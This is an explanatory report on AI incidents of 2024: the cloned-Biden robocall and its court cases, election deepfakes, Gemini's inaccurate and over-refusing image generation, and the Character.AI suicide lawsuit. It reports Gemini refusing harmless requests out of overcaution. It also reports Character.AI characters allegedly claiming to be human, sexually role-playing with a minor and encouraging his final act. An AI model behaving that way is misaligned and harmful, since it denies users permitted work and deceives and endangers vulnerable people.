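# AI incidents that shaped public debate in 2024

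## The fake Biden robocall and deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Several incidents in 2024 shaped how the public and lawmakers talked about artificial intelligence (AI), especially in the United States. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a fake voice of President Joe Biden told them to skip the state's primary. Deepfakes then appeared in elections around the world, Google's Gemini chatbot generated inaccurate images of people, and a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide.

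A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them.

Two groups argued over these incidents. The present-harms camp holds that AI policy should prioritize the damage AI already does, such as bias, deception and injury to users, while the catastrophic-risk camp would prioritize the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control.

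### The call

The most detailed account of the robocall is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator. In it, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call. Investigators had Kramer's emails and texts, and a long recorded interview in which he explained most of his choices.

On Friday, January 19, 2024, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 calls that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician turned it into speech on the website of ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated speech, and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

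The fake Biden voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary. It said "What a bunch of malarkey," a Biden catchphrase that Kramer included deliberately, and then told listeners to "save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, meaning he made the calls display a telephone number that was not his own. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he found one in federal campaign-finance filings. It belonged to the treasurer of a committee that was urging Democrats to write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. The FCC redacted the treasurer's identity, but Fortune (2024) named her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

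Kramer scheduled the calls for 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, January 21, two days before the primary. By 7:12 Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 of them. At about 6:17 a man called Sullivan to ask about the political call he had just received from her, and by eight she had received calls from ten more unfamiliar numbers. She left her dinner to deal with it. On Monday morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office, and she spent the day correcting the message for as many people as she could.

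Kramer says he did this to alarm people into regulating AI. Some of the evidence fits that account. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her press contacts, and that he knew she would "blow it up." Other evidence fits badly. On Monday he texted the magician a link to a news story with the word "shhhhhhh." The magician later declared in court papers that Kramer had told him a spoofed call could not be traced, and said publicly that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted responsibility on February 26, after five weeks of hiding his role and three days after the magician went to the press. That delay is harder to explain as part of a public warning than a day or two of secrecy would be.

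### What the $6 million was for

The FCC based the fine on $1,000 per spoofed call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled that because it judged the conduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. Its staff checked a sample of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had displayed Sullivan's number. At $2,000 per call, the fine for the sample came to $6 million. Fining all the calls would have brought it to about $19 million, but the commission said that checking every call can take a long time and that the smaller total was already enough to punish and deter.

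Kramer's offense was falsifying the caller ID. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids transmitting misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. According to the order, a violation does not depend on what the call says. The cloned voice was used as evidence of Kramer's intent and as one reason for the size of the penalty. Under this law, he would still have been liable if he had hired a human impressionist and displayed Sullivan's number, but not if he had used the cloned voice and displayed his own.

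The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and requires the recipient's prior consent for most such calls to cellphones. On February 8, 2024, eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC unanimously ruled that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the commission's chair, said the ruling gave state attorneys general the right to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

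The ruling is narrower than the ban on AI robocalls that news stories often describe, because an AI-voiced call to someone who has agreed to receive it stays legal. It also changed less about Kramer's case than its timing suggests. His message was a recording, so it was "prerecorded" whether a person or a program had produced the voice. The ruling matters more for software that generates its speech during the call, where there may be no recording.

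The FCC had more success with the phone companies. An industry group that tracks suspicious calls from carrier to carrier traced these calls to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to put them on the network. Lingo had received them from Life Corp., which shares ownership with Voice Broadcasting, and Kramer was a Voice Broadcasting client. US carriers have to sign calls digitally to vouch for the number displayed. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes this system as the most significant and widely used defense against spoofing. The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million for apparent breaches of the signing rules. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to vet its customers more thoroughly. The company had earlier told Fortune that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed all the rules.

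### An acquittal, a default judgment and an unpaid fine

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A Belknap County jury acquitted him of all 22 counts in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

Kramer had never denied making the calls. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* reports his defense that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter-suppression law did not apply. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire out of its traditional early place in the primary calendar, the state had voted early anyway, and Biden had neither campaigned there nor put his name on the ballot. The party did eventually seat the state's delegates, and Biden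 won the vote through write-ins. Kramer also testified that he had wanted to sound a warning, and recalled thinking of the calls as "my one good deed this year." Jurors do not have to explain an acquittal, so it is hard to know which of these arguments persuaded them. The verdict does not establish that using a clone of a president's voice to tell people not to vote is lawful in an ordinary election.

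Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters, who also sued the companies. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared in court, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as conceded. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found that each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal robocall law and $1,000 under each of two state election laws. The magistrate judge tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly, bringing the damages to $7,500 per voter and $22,500 in all. On November 21, 2025, the district judge ordered Kramer to pay those sums and barred him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. His acquittal didn't prevent this judgment because the civil case involved different laws and a lower standard of proof.

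All three voters had realized that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. They still won their case because the law punishes the attempt. The League could show that it had spent staff time and money telling people that a primary vote would not affect their vote in November, and Sullivan was clearly miserable for two days. But neither the FCC nor the court identified anyone who stayed home because of the call. The spoofing law did not require the FCC to look for such a person, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that nobody stayed home.

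The League's Caren Short called the judgment a "critical precedent," which seems too strong. Nobody argued Kramer's side, and the magistrate judge only assumed for this case that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, noting that courts disagree on the question. An earlier ruling in the same lawsuit may prove more useful to future plaintiffs. In that ruling, the court held, over the companies' objections, that the call could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

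Kramer told Insurance Journal that he would not pay the three voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC. He is not yet breaking any obligation to the FCC, because its penalty is a forfeiture order, which the government must sue to collect if the target does not pay. Several phone carriers had challenged this procedure in an unrelated privacy case, arguing that it denied them a jury. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected their challenge 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T*. Roll Call (2026) reported that the procedure survived because the government has to go through a court to enforce a penalty.

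The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an unpaid order accrues no interest and carries no penalty for ignoring it. The FCC may not hold the order against the target in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. To collect the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and win a trial in which the target can have a jury and the FCC's findings carry no weight. The ruling therefore preserved the FCC's power to issue such penalties, but it also made clear that recipients can wait for a lawsuit before paying.

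Kramer would probably lose such a trial. The government could still use his emails and recorded admissions as evidence, and the straw-poll argument does little against a spoofing charge, which could rest entirely on the harm he meant to cause Sullivan. It is much less clear whether the trial will happen. The Congressional Research Service found that illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines, and that the Justice Department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. The department did sue Scott Rhodes within eight months after the FCC fined him $9,918,000 for spoofed robocalls in January 2021, and it eventually won a judgment for the full amount. By December 2026 the order against Kramer was 26 months old, and no news outlet appears to have reported a suit to collect the fine, although one may have been filed without coverage. The government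 has until late September 2029 to sue.

### Deepfakes in other elections

The New Hampshire robocall became a standard example of an election deepfake, but at least half of the recorded uses of AI in 2024 elections were very different from it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI for political content in elections worldwide that year. They sorted the cases by whether someone meant to deceive, and estimated what content similar to each deceptive case would have cost without AI.

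In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Some of these were chatbots getting election questions wrong, and some were satire. The largest group was campaigning, with 22 cases, and in 19 of those the apparent aim was only to improve campaign material. In Indonesia, for example, AI-generated cartoon avatars gave a likable image to Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom many people accuse of human rights abuses. He won the presidency. The avatars may well be objectionable, but nobody mistook them for real footage. Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to deliver news critical of the government, to protect human presenters from reprisals. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak with voters.

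In each of the 39 deceptive cases, doing the same work without AI would have cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most, for example to hire a video editor or voice actor. By that measure, the $150 Kramer paid was not especially cheap. Voice cloning mainly gave him speed, since he had a usable recording in Biden's voice 76 minutes after sending the script, on a Saturday morning.

Crude methods were also far more common. Editors in India cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Researchers call such edits cheap fakes. In the US election misinformation that the News Literacy Project documented, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. People in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

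Kapoor and Narayanan explain this pattern by arguing that spreading a false story has always been harder than producing one. The story has to reach people who want to believe it, and AI does little to help with that. Most people who accept a false story already agree with its message, and they don't need it to be well produced. The New Hampshire call fits this explanation reasonably well. Kramer still needed a voter list, a dialing company and a carrier, and his message only worked on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote.

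The two researchers had publicly predicted that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse, so they were testing their own forecast, and the count depends partly on their judgment of intent. They did correct an early version that said most of the uses were not deceptive, when the figure is exactly half (or 39 of 74, excluding four financial scams). A bigger problem is that the database holds only the fakes that somebody noticed. The researchers concede that it may have many gaps and point to a German Marshall Fund list of 133 entries, which covers a somewhat longer period but has the same limitation. The New Hampshire call came to light within minutes because Kramer had displayed the number of a woman who had every reason to raise the alarm. Nobody is similarly placed to report a convincing clip passed around a private chat group. The seven-to-one ratio is a little more reliable than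 the raw total because people miss cheap fakes too, but a good deepfake is presumably harder to spot than a clumsy edit.

The study also measured intent and cost, but not effects. It states that in every country that had voted so far in 2024, AI misinformation had much less impact than people had feared. This claim is based on nobody having seen a large impact, which is some evidence but not a measurement. If false content mostly reaches partisans who already agree with it, it may change few votes but still make people angrier at the other party.

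Deepfakes may also do harm by casting doubt on real footage. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the real dangers of the technology but leave it out of their analysis, which relies on a database of fakes and so could not cover authentic recordings that someone has falsely denied.

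The evidence still favors skeptics who argue that deepfakes did not swing the 2024 elections. The New Hampshire robocall was among the most notorious cases of the year, and its known damage was limited to one badly harassed party official, some diverted staff time and an unknown number of confused voters. The skeptics' forecast that better technology will not change this is less well supported. They argued partly that a human impersonator could have made the robocall almost as easily, because it was a static recording. That argument does not apply to a program that holds a different conversation with each voter.

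### The 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC for a waiver that would let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on cellphones without prior consent. Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the waiver would cover live conversations run by AI language models as well as recordings. Callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days. The group argued that the current rules are outdated and restrict political speech, that landlines already get unsolicited automated calls, and that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages.

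Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warned that an AI caller could make false promises on a candidate's behalf or manipulate a voter with incomplete information. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." She also said that groups with undisclosed donors had already used AI in that year's midterms to attach candidates' likenesses to inflammatory comments, but she did not say how many voters saw or believed them.

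The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the petition as pending on October 20, two weeks before the vote, and no ruling seems to have followed in time. Granting the petition would remove the consent rule for political calls to cellphones that met the conditions, and with it the recipient's right to sue over an unwanted artificial voice. In the New Hampshire case, that right accounted for $1,500 of each voter's $7,500. What Kramer did would still be illegal, because spoofing Sullivan's number would remain an offense. Swenson notes that some state and federal laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would also still apply.

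## Google Gemini's inaccurate images of people

A month after Kramer used an AI tool to mislead voters with a robocall, a second controversy broke out over Google Gemini, which generated inaccurate images of people when users made ordinary requests.

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini (formerly Bard), using a separate Google model, Imagen 2. Complaints increased sharply in the week of February 19, after a former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist." The post showed results for prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman," and nearly all of them depicted people of color. Robertson (2024), in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, described how right-wing accounts then began requesting images of historical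 groups.

The images that spread included a Black woman as a US founder and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. AP could not verify which prompts had produced them, but reporters at The Verge got similar results. When The Verge's Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s," Gemini returned what looked like Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922, so Robertson objected that such pictures erase a history of discrimination. But when Robertson requested the Founding Fathers on February 21, the people shown were almost exclusively white. Either Google was already changing the system or the results varied considerably between requests.

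Google apologized that day for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions." On February 22 it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, meanwhile attacked Google for "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming." Google published its explanation on February 23 in Prabhakar Raghavan's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). On February 27, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias," which he called completely unacceptable, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

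### How the tuning failed

Image models learn from large collections of captioned pictures and produce what best fits the prompt. If most captioned pictures of chief executives show white men, a model will tend to draw white men. It may also exaggerate the pattern, which *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) classes as amplification bias. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director," according to a study cited in the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. Robertson cites a Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" yielded images of only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" yielded images of what looked like people of color.

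Developers try to correct this by tuning, which is further training or instruction that shapes how a finished model responds. Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

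The prompt "a German soldier from 1943" triggered both problems. Without the tuning, Imagen 2 would probably have drawn white men, since most photographs of German soldiers from that time show them. The tuning pushed it to vary the people it drew, as it would have for "someone walking a dog." The date and the army largely determine what the soldier should look like, but the system had no exception for such prompts. One of Robertson's colleagues got a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. When Robertson used a desktop computer to request German soldiers, Gemini refused to draw any.

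That refusal is weak evidence of excessive caution, because Google may have blocked the prompt after the pictures spread and a Nazi-era soldier is a sensitive subject. Gemini's refusal to draw Vikings for another Verge reporter is better evidence. AP also found that Gemini would not depict the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, but AP ran those tests the day after Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

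*Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column in The New York Times, noted users' complaints that Gemini refused requests for images of people specified as white but not of people of other races. Google's explanation, general overcaution, should have affected every group. Raghavan wrote that "a white veterinarian with a dog" should work just as well as "a Black teacher in a classroom," and that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse any particular group, but he did not explain why refusals would mainly affect one.

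### Hidden prompt rewriting

Raghavan's post did not describe how the tuning worked. Many outsiders concluded that Gemini rewrote each user's prompt, adding words about race and gender before passing it to the image model. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* (2024) gave this as the cause and noted that OpenAI had done the same with DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT. Robertson's test is slight evidence for this explanation, because Gemini introduced its pictures as "diverse" US senators although the prompt had not contained that word.

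*Google's Culture of Fear* (Solana, 2024) gives the most detailed account, citing Google employees. They described a smaller language model used only to rewrite image requests. It might turn a request for an auto mechanic into several, such as one for an Asian mechanic and one for a Black woman with a wrench. Google had supposedly trained this model on examples that another model generated from several pages of diversity instructions. The account is plausible and fits the pictures, but the employees are anonymous and Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity programs.

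An experiment on other companies' models shows that added instructions can produce this kind of error. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a set of 756 entries recording which racial groups or genders took part in historical events. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the participants, then used software to classify the faces. With a plain prompt, DALL-E 3 correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups 64.9% of the time. Adding a phrase that asked for people from diverse racial groups cut this to 56.6%. They could not test Gemini because Google had already disabled its generation of images of people.

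DALL-E 3 got more than a third of these historical judgments wrong even without an instruction to make its images diverse, and adding that instruction made it less accurate. When a language model looked up the participants on Wikipedia and added those facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6%, higher than with no diversity instruction.

### Politics, haste or a crude fix

Critics who blamed Google's politics also pointed to Gemini's written answers. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, thought the answers had "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors." Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google only of timidly bending history to avoid bad press. After seeing the written answers, he blamed the company's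 political culture and called for Pichai's removal. These answers are better evidence of a political lean than the images, because a system that adds variety to image prompts can't explain an answer about Stalin.

An anonymous former Google researcher told The Free Press that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2024). One of Solana's sources said diversity work took "probably half of our engineering hours." Google said none of this was intentional. Co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that Gemini "leans left in many cases," but said the company did not know why and that other companies' models would do similar things under close testing, Quartz reported. His admission points less to a deliberate political plan than to developers' inability to control their models.

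Brin blamed the pictures mostly on "not thorough testing," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Pichai's note supports this, since he promised better launch procedures, evaluations and deliberate attempts to make the product fail before release. Google had been more careful in 2022, when the researchers who built the first Imagen decided against a public demonstration, partly because of concerns about bias. AP links the change to the race that followed ChatGPT. Silver objects that a request to draw Vikings or hockey players is about the most basic thing anyone could test. Solana's sources claim that the team had warnings about the problem before launch. If they are right, the failure was the decision to ship, and more testing would not have helped much.

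Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the intervention was inelegant and the problem solvable, but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. His explanation is close to Google's own and is the best supported one for the historical pictures. It explains why a system that produced welcome variety in pictures of dog walkers also applied it to Hitler's army, where it was absurd. A political motive would not easily explain pictures of Black Nazis.

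Even if a crude fix caused the errors, Google made a value judgment about what pictures should look like when it chose to show a range of people. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said during the controversy that Google would keep doing this for open-ended prompts. Politics may also have influenced which mistakes the staff thought to look for. That would help explain how such obvious errors got through, but nobody outside Google has seen the test records that could settle the question.

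### Alphabet's shares and the return of people

Investors were alarmed, and Solana reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $70 billion in market value. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) put the company's value at $1.7 trillion, so the loss was about 4%. It is unclear how much of the fall the pictures caused, since investors also doubted that Google could keep up with OpenAI. Alphabet later recovered, and in May 2026 Fortune carried a Bloomberg story saying that AI successes had put it in position to become the world's biggest company.

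Pichai had promised to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. At the end of August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* (2024) announced that pictures of people would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. 9to5Google noted that the new version would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals or any minors.

Later tests suggest that Google's image models have gone back to the older problem. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 60 prompts, some of which leave race and gender open, such as "farmer," and some of which do not, such as "pope" or "samurai." Imagen 3 rarely added people who didn't belong, but it showed too little variety where the prompt left room for it, as did most of the other models. Only Adobe's Firefly had much of a tendency to overcorrect. The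 best results on both kinds of error came from having a language model work out who could plausibly appear and then rewrite the prompt. Rewriting prompts therefore need not cause Gemini's mistake, as long as it takes account of what the user asked for.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestri generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic." More than 96% of the people looked white. That share matches neither the US population nor the world's, though no single mix is correct for "a person." Balestri used the version of the model that Google sells to software developers, so the Gemini app may behave differently.

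### The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said that day, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) says that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It does not name the model, which is almost certainly Gemini. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, a more political explanation than Google's. It also cites a model that advised against misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*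 had earlier attributed a similar answer to Gemini.

Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking," a model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Under "ideological neutrality," developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A company could therefore keep a diversity instruction by disclosing it, although an inaccurate picture of the Founding Fathers would still be a problem under the truth-seeking principle.

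The order's binding rules apply to models that produce "natural-language responses," so they do not directly cover image generators, even though the order's leading example came from one. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, extends the guidance on paperwork to image tools only "where practicable." If Solana's sources are right, however, a language model wrote the prompts that led to the inaccurate images, and a chatbot like Gemini is also a language model.

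Vought's memo is milder than the order in other ways. It drops the phrase "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle and mostly requires vendors to provide documents. They must supply a usage policy, a description of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the model's hidden instructions or the results of bias tests. Contracts must allow termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

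The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows one agency putting this into practice. Since May 8, 2026, the department's contracting officers have had to include a clause on the two principles in new contracts that involve language models. The rule does not cover the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's laboratories. Vendors must also submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, which the rule defines as systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes. They must therefore look for the kind of skew Google was trying to correct, and correct it without appearing to take a political side.

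The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has moved more slowly. Its first draft clause, in March 2026, gave DEI as an example of ideological dogma, MeriTalk reported. The GSA issued a revised draft on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations asked the agency to remove the "unbiased AI" terms from the revised draft. They argued that nobody has defined how to measure neutrality or historical accuracy, so an administration that tests models against its own benchmarks could punish companies for answers it dislikes. Comments closed on August 3, and the GSA does not appear to have adopted a final clause by early December.

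## The Character.AI lawsuit over a teenager's suicide

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after using Character.AI's chatbots for more than ten months. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide.

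### How the app kept users talking

Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which maintain a continuing personal relationship with a user, often while playing a character. Users can pick a celebrity, a tutor or someone from a television series, or create their own character. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) describes how this works. The creator enters a name, picture, short description and greeting, and can add a longer "definition," usually sample dialogue. Users can also write a persona for themselves. After the greeting, a large language model generates everything the character says, based on the role, the conversation so far and the patterns in its training text.

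The result is a partner that is available at any hour and rarely breaks from the story. Once a conversation has become romantic, the most fitting next message is usually romantic too. Other features made the characters seem more human. Three dots appeared while the model generated a reply, as if someone were typing, and the replies included hesitations such as "Uhm." When users asked, many characters insisted they were real people.

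Garcia alleged that the company chose these features because they kept people on the app longer and produced more conversations for training its models. Her lawyers later wrote in a brief that by 2023 nearly two million people a day were using the app, for an average of two hours each.

Creators had less control over their characters than the setup screen implied. In June 2024 a tester for Garcia's side opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character, with instructions that the character would never kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the character "kissed" the tester. Garcia's side ran about two hours of tests to illustrate defects, so the result shows that such an instruction could fail but gives little evidence of how often it did.

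### What Garcia alleged

Most of what the public knows about Sewell's use of the app comes from his mother's side, and no court tested it. According to her complaint, he started on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. By early summer he had become withdrawn and quit the junior varsity basketball team. His school cited him six times for being late because he could not wake up in the morning. Late that year he began spending his snack money on the app's $9.99 monthly subscription. A therapist who saw him five times in November and December diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, advised him to spend less time on social media.

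Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleged that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with him even though he had mentioned his age in chats. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. On February 23, 2024, after he got in trouble at school, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He found the phone five days later and told the character he would come home to her. It replied, urging him to do so, and he died soon afterward.

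That final exchange is the best-known part of the case, but it is ambiguous on its own. It never mentions death, and a model continuing a love story could easily have given the same reply to someone describing a visit. The earlier chats are more damaging. Garcia alleged that after Sewell expressed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject, and that one reply dismissed a doubt he raised about going ahead. In another exchange, however, he promised the character he would keep living, apparently in answer to a plea not to hurt himself. The model seems to have had no consistent way of handling the subject. Garcia testified that it never told him it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help.

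It is harder to establish whether the app caused his death. His decline began soon after he first used it, which supports Garcia's claim. But he may also have been growing unhappy for other reasons and turned to the app for comfort, and both explanations could be true. Her lawyers had read a message he sent the character minutes before he died and called it the most significant evidence, but its wording is missing from the public copy of their brief. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read it because the company claimed her son's last messages were trade secrets.

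Some of the chats are also labeled "edited," since users could rewrite a character's replies. Garcia said she could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful.

### Defective design and Google's part

Garcia relied mainly on product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Garcia argued that the app's design was unsafe for minors and that the company had failed to warn them or their parents. Her other claims included negligence and deceptive trade practices.

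Her complaint said the company could have made the app safer by removing the typing dots and the "um"s, stopping characters from claiming to be human, displaying its disclaimers more prominently and limiting sexual material to adults. App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 and over until the summer of 2024, when the minimum age went up to 17.

The case against Google was based on its history with Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had worked on LaMDA, a conversational language model, as Google engineers. Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left that November to start Character.AI. In May 2023 the company partnered with Google's cloud business, which supplied the specialized chips its model needed. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed Character.AI's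 technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology, money and staff and was in effect a co-creator of the app. The 2024 deal, which attracted the most attention, came five months after Sewell's death and cannot have contributed to it. The earlier links were more important. Engineers had allegedly first built the underlying model at Google, and Google supplied chips while Sewell was using the app. Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. According to Tech Policy Press, its spokesperson also said Google had access to the startup's underlying models but not to its products or data.

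### The free-speech defense

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit under the First Amendment. It relied on its users' right to receive speech and did not claim that the chatbot had rights of its own. Its lawyers wrote that "the medium makes no difference." According to Courthouse News, they cited older suits that had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

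Garcia replied that output is not speech unless a human intends to communicate something by it. According to the National Constitution Center, her side cited a 1983 appeals ruling about Blackie, a "talking" cat whose owners had tried to assert its right to free speech. The judges found that Blackie was not a person with such rights. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a supporting brief that language models produce text by statistical methods, without expressive purpose, and that the court needed evidence about the technology before it could rule on the question.

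The cat comparison is a poor answer to the company's argument. If the right to free speech belongs to readers, it matters less that nobody meant the words, and Character.AI's users clearly read its output as fiction and conversation. But winning that point would not have won the company the case, because even protected speech can sometimes lead to liability, and some of Garcia's complaints, such as the lack of an age check, had little to do with what the characters said.

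### What the court decided in May 2025

In an *Order* (2025) signed on May 20 and filed the next day, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the suit go ahead. When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would make a valid case. The order therefore contains no findings about what happened to Sewell.

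Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to. But the company still had to show that the app's output was speech, and Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." They had compared the app to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it was similar in the relevant way. She pointed to a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to a language model.

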